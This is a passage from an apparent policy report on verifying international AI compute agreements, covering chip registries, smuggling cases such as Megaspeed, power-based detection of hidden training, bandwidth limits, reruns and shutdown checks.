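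The effect of the wait depends on how useful the new model is. If it makes research s times as fast as the old one, then during a wait of W days the old model does the work that the new one would have done in W/s days. The delay is therefore:

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

A 90-day wait delays research by about 8 days if the model would have sped it up by 10%, 45 days if it would have doubled the speed, and 81 days if it would have made it ten times as fast. The delay is therefore short when AI contributes little and longest when self-improvement is fastest. The rule also limits a company to four to six rounds a year in which one model helps to build the next.

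The wait alone would not add much time for alignment research, however. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of that research could greatly reduce the danger, but at 90 days or less per generation, the waits would take at least four generations to add up to a year. The rule also doesn't limit how large each improvement may be. Someone would have to define "much stronger", which brings back the problems of capability scores, and a company could split one big advance into several small ones. During the wait, the finished model would sit in the company's data centre, ready for use if the company broke the rule.

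Companies have already accepted some delays of this length. In late November, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by six weeks, according to Faisal. OpenAI paused training and evaluating its top models in September, and its leaders wrote that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

### What each limit requires states to reveal

The table compares these proposals with a compute cap.

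| Limit | Known in advance? | Checkable from outside? | Holds as methods improve? | Usable between rival states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Partly, from chips, running time and electricity | No, the cap has to fall | Most promising, with inspections |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly, from small runs | Only if the developer publishes the pretrained model | Yes for pre-training, no for post-training | Difficult: auditors need the raw model, code and data |
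| Measured capability | Poorly | Only for models that outsiders can use | Yes, if the tests keep up | Difficult: secret models stay hidden |
| Share of compute for research | Yes, the company sets its budget | No | Partly, because it slows the search for methods | Very difficult: auditors need the research logs |
| Wait between models | Yes, once the model is finished | No | Partly: it limits how often models improve, but not by how much | Difficult: auditors need records of internal use |

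All four alternatives measure danger or progress better than FLOP in at least one respect, but checking them requires an inspector to examine the developer's internal work. Dean and Larsen's log is the most intrusive, because it would show a foreign auditor which experiments a company was running, along with the code and data. A rival government would value that information more than almost anything else the company has. Neither the United States nor China is likely to hand it over, least of all for a military project.

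Published models are an exception, because anyone can download and test them. If the release includes the version from before post-training, anyone can also measure its loss, as Ivanov did. Many leading Chinese models are available this way. But a state that wanted to break an agreement would not publish the model that broke it.

Access is much less of an obstacle within one country, because a government can order its own companies to admit evaluators. The two sides could then exchange only the results, such as a statement that no laboratory had gone below a loss of 0.70, but each would have to trust officials who answer to a rival government. By contrast, each side could check a statement about training compute at least partly for itself, by counting chips and reading electricity meters.

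## Registering and tracking AI chips

Counting the AI chips in a data centre proves little unless inspectors also know how many exist and where the rest are. The best place to start counting is the factory, because very few companies can make these chips.

### From the factory to the scrapheap

An AI chip has two main parts. A logic die does the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins them into one component. The company names in the table come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

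| Stage | Who does it | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, alone | Machines delivered and running |
| Logic fabrication | TSMC, for almost all advanced chips | Silicon wafers started, working dies per wafer |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Stacks shipped to each packaging plant |
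| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Finished chips, by serial number |
| Server assembly | Many manufacturers | Chips received, chips shipped in servers |
| Sale and resale | Cloud companies, dealers, other owners | Serial numbers sent and received |
| Disposal | Owners and recyclers | Chips destroyed in front of a witness |

Packaging is the natural stage at which to register a chip, because that is when a usable chip first exists. Earlier stages provide a check on the count. For example, if each chip needs eight memory stacks and a packaging plant has received eight million stacks, it should produce about a million chips, minus failures. Counting gets much harder after server assembly, when the chips are spread among many owners.

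The United States already uses these factories as checkpoints. A January 2025 rule treats an advanced logic chip as a restricted AI chip unless approved or authorised designers or packaging firms show otherwise, according to a notice from the Commerce Department's export-control office (BIS, 2026). McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the government had not fully enforced Biden-era restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. The government reimposed those restrictions in November 2026.

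### Chips that China makes itself

China's own factories are outside this system. China cannot buy EUV machines, so its chipmakers rely on older deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which ASML also sells. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban exporting these older machines to China.

China's output of AI chips is still small by world standards. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese owners held 1.12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 5.5% of the world total. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, that figure includes Huawei's Ascend chips and the weaker chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export rules. So if the estimate is right, China had made fewer than 1.12 million H100-equivalents for itself by then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise a newer Epoch AI dataset that tracks where chips end up instead of who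 owns them. The dataset puts about 10% of the computing power delivered since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States.

Even a small share of AI chips can be enough to exceed a training limit. All 1.12 million H100-equivalents working together would reach 10^24 FLOP in 37 minutes and 10^27 in 26 days. A treaty that includes China would therefore need inspectors inside Chinese chip factories. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Secret factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build secretly, though that would change if much weaker chips became enough to exceed a limit.

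Export controls may make AI chips harder to track in the long run. They slow China down, but they also give it a strong reason to build a complete supply chain of its own, and no Dutch, Taiwanese or Korean company could then report what that supply chain produces.

### What a registry would record

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track production. Only three call for inspections of chip factories, although a registry that relies on manufacturers' own figures is easy to falsify when chips are first recorded.

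The packaging plant would create an entry for each chip, with its serial number, model and rated speed. Later holders would add the owner, the building and the date someone last confirmed the chip was there. The entry should also name any large tenant, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use.

For transfers, the simplest safeguard is to make both sides report. The chip stays on the seller's account until the buyer's report matches, so a seller whose shipment disappears has to explain it. Each building then has to balance its books:

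closing stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures − chips destroyed

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes physical checks in which inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. These checks require access but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several sites can train one model together and partly because the chip supply chain is narrow.

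An owner could evade chip tracking by labeling working chips as scrap. At the failure rate given earlier, a cluster of 100,000 chips has about 17,500 hardware failures a year. If one failure in ten ended with a discarded chip, 1,750 chips would leave the site each year. Inspectors would have to match their serial numbers and watch them being crushed.

### The 16-chip line

A registry also needs a threshold below which nobody has to report their chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses its limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities as this threshold.

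The limit allows only six of Nvidia's GB200 chips. AI servers commonly hold eight chips, so a university department or hospital with a single new server would have to declare it, and probably move it to a monitored site and use it remotely. As chips get faster, the limit will allow fewer of them.

The number of sites is a bigger problem than the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Inspectors could cover that share by dealing with five head offices. The other 29% is nearly six million H100-equivalents. If a twentieth of those were in clusters of 100, inspectors would have about 2,900 small sites to register and monitor.

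The threshold is this low because the cap is low. A cluster of 16 chips would take about five years to reach the cap. The table applies the same margin to higher caps, using the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip.

| Compute cap | Cluster that needs five years to reach it | Approximate cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | $500,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 160 | $5 million |
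| 10^26 FLOP | 1,600 | $50 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 16,000 | $500 million |

Nearly all universities and small firms could keep their machines unmonitored under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but if the cap were 10^24, the monitoring threshold could not rise much without letting unmonitored clusters break it. Even with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, a hundred owners who each kept that many could together reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if they found an efficient way to train over the internet. Ordinary gaming cards are another gap. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, and treaty negotiators would have to decide whether to exclude them too.

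### How much of today's stock can be traced

If a registry started tomorrow, tens of millions of chips would already have been sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many of them outsiders can trace. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI had attributed 15.7 million to named companies. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI had located the data centres for only 15% of the chips, about three million, but it had looked only for large data centres.

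The 20.2 million figure appears to count H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since Epoch AI elsewhere puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI guesses that only 16 million of these were running, assuming three months between sale and operation. If so, some four million were in warehouses, on ships or waiting for installation, when they are easiest to divert.

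These figures are already old. Epoch AI's Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's total AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would become about 50 million by the end of 2026. Suppliers other than Nvidia also matter. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Those chips have about a tenth of the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

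Epoch AI's estimates are good evidence of who the big owners are, but they fall far short of a registry. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners using company revenue and analysts' estimates, and nobody has matched serial numbers to buildings. One input, for example, is Nvidia's statement that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. The ownership figures also omit smuggled chips and don't show who is renting the hardware or what they use it for. Some sales count as complete when the chips reach a server assembler, before the final owner has them.

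Rapid growth is an argument for starting a registry early. If total compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip is registered, chips sold before the registry began will make up only 15% of the stock after two years. Those older chips could still be enough to exceed a compute cap, because the cap is a fixed amount of compute rather than a share of the stock. The 3.36 million H100-equivalents with small or unknown owners could reach 10^27 FLOP in under nine days if somebody brought them together. Finding chips that owners have hidden is a separate problem from registering the rest.

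### Locating a chip by signal delay

Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so several proposals would have chips report where they are. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the time the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which gives a maximum distance:

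distance ≤ 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip over fibre in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia but not in Beijing, which is 4,500 kilometres away, because that round trip would take at least 45 milliseconds. Radio links are up to one and a half times as fast as fibre, so a careful verifier would allow for 750 kilometres.

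Owners can add delay but cannot remove it, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. Each millisecond the chip takes to prepare its answer adds another 100 kilometres of uncertainty. Precision therefore depends on having servers nearby, and the method is poor at showing which country a chip is in when it is close to a border. For example, a reply that reaches Hanoi in 3 milliseconds could have come from southern China.

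Scher and Thiergart see the chip's secret key as the main security problem. Anyone who extracts it can install it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which will respond correctly while the real chip runs elsewhere. They think chips need better protection against tampering before the method is reliable. A chip that is offline does not respond, so a long period without a response would have to be a reason for inspection.

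This level of precision is suitable for export controls, where the main concern is whether a chip is in the wrong country. It is less suitable for a treaty between the United States and China, because both have many lawful data centres and inspectors would need to distinguish one building from another. Inspectors could locate chips much more precisely by placing their own server inside each declared facility, but they would already be on site and could count the chips.

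### What American law requires in December 2026

American law does not yet require location checks, but the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Five days later the text of the House bill included the act, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the bill but was expected to within days.

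The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods of checking where chips are, including signal delay and periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that an owner who knows when an audit is coming can move chips before it starts. Exported chips would need some mechanism within a year of enactment, twice as long as the original bill allowed, and stronger mechanisms could take four years. Commerce could, but would not have to, keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because a later treaty could use it. This seems right, since the record would be the closest thing yet to an international registry.

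The act covers only exported chips, but 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States. A treaty partner would want to see the chips there too.

Industry has disagreed about whether tracking is possible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account. Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that it says helps detect smuggling.

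### What smugglers have shown

US export controls are the closest thing to a real test of tracking chips when the other side resists. The rules change often. Under a rule in the Federal Register, the government has reviewed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case since January 2026, provided that a third party tests the chips in the United States and the buyer has adequate security. Sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China are still banned, and the AI Overwatch Act would write that ban into law for at least 18 months.

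On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He added in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that no company can stop smuggling alone.

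Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China. McGuire, drawing partly on reporting by the *New York Times*, describes how Megaspeed got the chips. In autumn 2023 the United States blocked sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a new Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed, which became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after that. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, borrowed billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. The sellers needed no licence because the buyer was formally Singaporean.

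Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received but did not get a number. McGuire considers that number the most important fact the hearings were supposed to establish.

A registry with serial numbers could have provided it, at least for chips that reached Megaspeed through declared sales. It would have helped less with establishing who owned the company. A shell company can report its chips accurately and keep them in Singapore while Chinese developers use them over the internet. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott cites reports of such remote use in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A rule issued on 16 November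 requires licences for chip exports to those three countries as well as Indonesia and Brazil, and bars China from renting large numbers of chips that it is not allowed to buy.

Smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to cheating under a treaty. China has no duty to help the United States enforce its export controls, whereas a treaty would oblige China to admit inspectors and punish smugglers at home. But a government that decided to cheat would have far greater means than a trading company, including laboratories that could extract keys from chips and the power to order customs officers to ignore smuggled chips.

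### Capping production

Governments could also limit how many chips the world makes. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues include production caps. A cap would be relatively simple to enforce, because inspectors would watch a few factories and would not need to know how the chips were used. It would also slow the growth of inference and automated research, which a limit on training runs does not restrict.

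A cap on chip production would do almost nothing to stop a single large training run. The 50 million H100-equivalents that may exist at the end of 2026 could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 14 hours, and any one of the largest owners has enough to do it within weeks. A cap would, however, slow the growth of the total stock. If factories add 30 million H100-equivalents during 2026 and governments hold them to that rate, the stock would reach about 110 million at the end of 2028, compared with about 340 million if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year.

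The cap would have to limit computing power, since a limit on the number of chips would only encourage manufacturers to make faster ones. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% in one quarter, but the total computing power shipped doubled. Even a limit on computing power would miss some improvements. By Li's estimate, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

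Production caps are also poorly targeted, because they would raise prices for hospitals and weather services as well as for AI developers. Demand for AI chips already exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Somebody would also have to divide up the permitted chips, and doing so in proportion to past deliveries would give the United States about seven for every one that went to China.

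## Checking what declared data centres are running

A registry may show that a data centre holds 100,000 AI chips, but inspectors still have to establish that nobody is using them for a prohibited training run. The owner will not want a foreign government to see its models, its customers' data or any military work. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, an ideal scheme would show one party that another is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

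Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation. Training and inference both consist of basic arithmetic on the same chips. Inspectors therefore have to observe the chips while they run, or obtain records that the owner can't falsify.

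### Shavit's plan and its successors

Much of the later research builds on a design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). At random moments, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the model it holds. The software then computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if any of the copied numbers did. The chip stores the hash, and the chip's owner stores the copy. The owner also keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

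Inspectors later pick some chips at random, check them for tampering and collect the hashes. For each hash, the owner must supply a transcript that leads to the copied numbers, and a secure computer reruns enough of the transcript to test it. The inspectors learn how much compute the run used without seeing the model.

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, because a large run uses thousands and a single incriminating hash is enough. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, with 90% probability and within 30 days of its end, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Shavit assumed a world stock equal to about 30 million H100s. For the 50 million that may exist at the end of 2026, the same formula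 gives about 380 inspectors. That number would rise to 3,800 if the limit were 10^24 FLOP and fall to 38 if it were 10^26.

A later paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the task into six largely independent layers that can check one another. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network, and physical sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

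*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford group's own report (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to IAPS, a policy institute whose staff contributed to it. Its tools differ somewhat from those in the report by Baker and colleagues. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, only the Harack report includes bandwidth limits, and only the Baker report includes reruns of declared work.

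### Inspectors, cameras and code

Scher and Thiergart would use inspectors and cameras to count chips and keep them in the building. These can also detect whether anyone modifies or rewires the chips, but cameras can't show what the chips are calculating.

Inspectors could find out what a declared data centre is running by reading the code, which needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart stress that more access can often make up for immature tools. To protect secrets, the inspectors might live on site and have limited contact with their home country. They would still have trouble confirming that the code they were shown was the code running on the chips, and a government would be very reluctant to show them code from a military project.

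### What power readings show

During a large training run, chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. In 2026, researchers tested several ways of detecting it.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a detector that identifies training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the detector. It separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. Against the hardest disguises it had not seen before, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The owner's software reports the chip readings, so the method needs hardware that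 stops the owner from falsifying them.

An external sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. It caught at least 99% of training under three of four methods of disguising it. Under the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, which rose to at least 98% after they added a rule to detect when training updates the model. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a hidden run would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours.

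Both detectors learned from examples of training. Scher and Thiergart suggest recording the power pattern of approved work instead, while inspectors have temporary access to the code. Afterwards, the inspectors only check that new readings match the recorded pattern. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 GPU with a small language model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

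The weak point is the original recording. If it includes some training, the monitor may later classify training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors can test the monitor by running work that they know to be training, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every faulty recording. Inspectors would therefore have to control what runs on the chips while they make the recording.

At Kimpson's rate, 100,000 chips would also produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors may be able to manage this by ignoring isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands of monitors together. But none of these experiments used more than eight chips at once, so nobody has shown that this works.

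A single meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). When the operator hid nothing, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate, which would mean about three false alarms a day per meter. Against the best disguise they found, a full day of readings still caught at least 87% of runs, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In small-scale training experiments, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss.

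These results come from a model of a data centre in which the hidden run took 90% of the AI load. A run that used 1% of a large site would be far harder to see. Because the meter detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger it.

### Slow connections between groups of chips

Inspectors could make training impractical, rather than watch for it, by limiting how fast chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that serve users. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into "pods" of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside.

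In their example, many pods train the 405-billion-parameter Llama model together, and each pod sends out a proposed change to every parameter after each step. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. A pod that serves users sends and receives only text. At about 40,000 tokens a second and roughly two bytes per token, it needs 85 kilobytes per second, so training needs 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

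Developers can reduce the bandwidth that training needs by compressing model updates and exchanging them less often. Scher and Thiergart assume this could cut the requirement 10,000-fold, to 13 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which would be enough for text inference but would make training about 100 times slower, even with the assumed saving.

These numbers are illustrative. Loading the model into a pod would take 75 days under the limit, so inspectors would have to permit a fast connection periodically, perhaps every 48 hours. Services that produce images or video might not be possible under the limit at all. A pod can also train a model by itself. At the standard conversion, a pod of 128 H100-equivalents reaches 10^24 FLOP in 226 days and 10^25 in just over six years, so pods of this size are much safer under a cap of 10^25 than under one of 10^24.

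Inspectors using this method need to see cables and network equipment but not code, so it is one of the few checks that the operators of a military data centre might accept.

Reinforcement learning makes both power readings and bandwidth limits less effective. In the earlier example, where a model writes 100 answers and trains on the best ten, 77% of the compute goes to writing the answers, which is inference. Inspectors could see most of the run and have no reason to object. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that training and inference may become too similar for rules to depend on the difference.

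### Records signed by the chips

Chips can also provide evidence of what they have run. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which can then use the chip's secret key to sign statements about what the chip does. Baker and colleagues describe certificates that would confirm which code and data produced a particular model. The chip would have to issue certificates for all its work, so that its owner couldn't leave out a job they wanted to hide.

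A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two sides approve a program and run it on their data without showing that data to each other. Inspectors could then receive only a pass or a fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined in a pilot of confidential safety tests.

This would be the most precise evidence available if the chips were secure enough, but they probably aren't. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A state also has unlimited physical access to its own chips, which is why Shavit wanted inspectors to examine a sample by hand.

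*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a separate processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could check compliance with a limit on training compute and block work that breaks the rules. The owner or a group of states might set those rules. This mechanism would partly automate a treaty's enforcement. But anyone who gained control of it could shut down a rival's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement.

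### Rerunning a sample of the work

Inspectors can test an owner's declarations by repeating some of the work. The owner logs what its chips did and hands over hashes of the records, so that it can't change them later. Inspectors choose pieces at random, and a computer cluster that both sides trust runs them again. If a fraction p of the logged work is really prohibited training under a false description, and inspectors rerun n pieces, then:

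chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Share of work that is prohibited | Chance of catching it with 300 reruns | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

In 30 days, 100,000 H100-equivalents can do about 10^26 FLOP of training, so 1% of their work is 10^24 FLOP, the lowest cap in the treaty proposals. If each piece of work takes 128 chips an hour, a trusted cluster of 128 chips could rerun 300 pieces in 12.5 days. A larger fleet needs more reruns for the same chance of detection, because the same violation is a smaller share of its work. OpenAI may have had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For a fleet of that size, 10^24 FLOP is 0.06% of a month's capacity, and a 95% chance of finding it would take about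 5,300 reruns.

These figures assume that the log is complete and that the owner can't predict which pieces of work inspectors will choose. If the owner leaves the prohibited work out of the log, inspectors won't find it by rerunning logged work.

Reruns also have to be reliable. If a rerun exposes a false entry only half the time, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to 78%. Honest work can also fail the test, because many AI jobs do not give exactly the same result twice. According to *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), exact matching would reject every legitimate rerun of such work. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance how far two results may differ. If 1% of honest pieces still failed, 300 reruns would produce about three false alarms, as many as the genuine violations expected when p is 1%.

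A network tap can make part of the log harder to falsify. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device that computes hashes of everything entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors keep only the hashes, so when they ask about a piece of traffic, the owner has to produce stored data that match the hash and show which declared job the data came from. The device would make it difficult for the owner to get a secretly trained model out through the monitored cables, though it wouldn't prevent the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

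### Proving what a training run did

Proof-of-learning uses reruns to check a whole training run. The developer saves the model at intervals, together with the data used in between, and a verifier repeats some intervals to see whether they lead to the next saved version. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers have since shown that a cheat can construct records that pass using less computation than honest training. Baker and colleagues therefore list how to detect such fakes among the main unsolved problems.

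Cryptographic proofs could let the verifier check a computation without rerunning it. The developer would supply a mathematical proof that it had carried out the stated computation, and a "zero-knowledge" version would reveal nothing else about the model or data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes early prototypes. Such proofs take a lot of computation to produce, and some methods work only for tiny models, according to *Training Witnesses* (2026).

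Even a perfect proof confirms only that the declared run took place, and inspectors also need evidence that no other run did. They can get it through compute accounting, adding up the work they have verified and comparing it with what the chips could have done. If they account for 95% of a month's work on 100,000 H100-equivalents, the remaining 5% is enough for 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is well below a cap of 10^26 but five times a cap of 10^24. To verify the lower cap, they would have to account for at least 99% of the work.

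Sensors outside the chip may not be able to achieve such precision. Baker and colleagues consider them best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared use. Low caps therefore require much better verification technology and many more inspectors.

### Switching chips off

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires chips to be switched off when other checks fail, and requires inspectors, or another approved method, to keep confirming that they stay off. A power meter can do most of this checking. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws at least 100 megawatts when busy, so a reading near zero is strong evidence that the chips are off. Inspectors would also have to check batteries and generators, and owners would need to run essential computing, such as hospital records systems, in a different building.

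Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for declared sites, but *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that it would end the economic benefits of inference. At $31,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3.1 billion, and if they last five years, every idle day wastes about $1.7 million. A government would find it much easier to sign a treaty that kept most of its chips working.

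### Equipment that both sides can trust

Inspectors worry that a data centre's owner has altered the measuring devices to hide violations, while the owner worries that the devices contain hidden transmitters or a way to sabotage the data centre.

Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same design, keep it as simple as possible and publish it. Each side could watch the devices being made, scan them, and take a random sample apart. By the same sampling formula, if 1% of devices are doctored, dismantling 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sealed cases that reveal tampering would protect the devices after installation, and the owner could keep them off the internet and control what data leaves the building.

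The inspectors' side would supply and operate the trusted cluster for reruns, so that the inspectors could believe the results. The owner would guard the room, search people on their way out and block radio signals, perhaps by enclosing the whole room in metal. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the need for shared trust. Their device splits the light in an optical fibre, so that the owner can read every hash sent to the inspectors and check that it contains nothing extra.

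Limits on outgoing data protect models better than they protect training methods. If inspectors could take out one megabyte a day, copying the 810 gigabytes of the Llama model would take more than 2,000 years. But a description of a new training method might fit into a few kilobytes. Owners would therefore want to check the content of every report, and the best reports would contain little more than a pass or a fail.

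### What governments could use now

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each method would take to develop.

| Method | What it can establish | Estimated development time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Which chips are on site | Under 1 year |
| Switching chips off | That no work is taking place | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of gates | That nobody secretly moves chips in or out | Under 2 years |
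| Bandwidth limits | That pods are not training a model together | Under 2 years |
| Power patterns of approved work | That chips are still doing similar work | Under 2 years |
| Rerunning declared work | That the declared work took place | 1 to 5 years |
| Separate processors in sealed enclosures | Which work each chip does, with the option of blocking it | 2 to 5 years |

The time needed to develop these methods counts only from when someone funds the work. The experiments of 2026 suggest that power monitoring is still at an early stage. Baker and colleagues expect determined states could get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress. They want governments and companies to fund pilot projects and hire teams to try to defeat the equipment.

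An agreement signed soon would therefore have to begin with resident inspectors, slow connections between pods and, where those were not enough, keeping chips switched off. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start just as quickly. Baker and colleagues suggest financial rewards, anonymous reporting and regular private meetings between employees and inspectors. How well these would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the government that ordered it.

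## Finding data centres that nobody declared

Monitoring declared sites achieves little if the prohibited training happens elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored facility, and finding chips that are already hidden. They argue that finding hidden chips will fail first as the compute limit falls.

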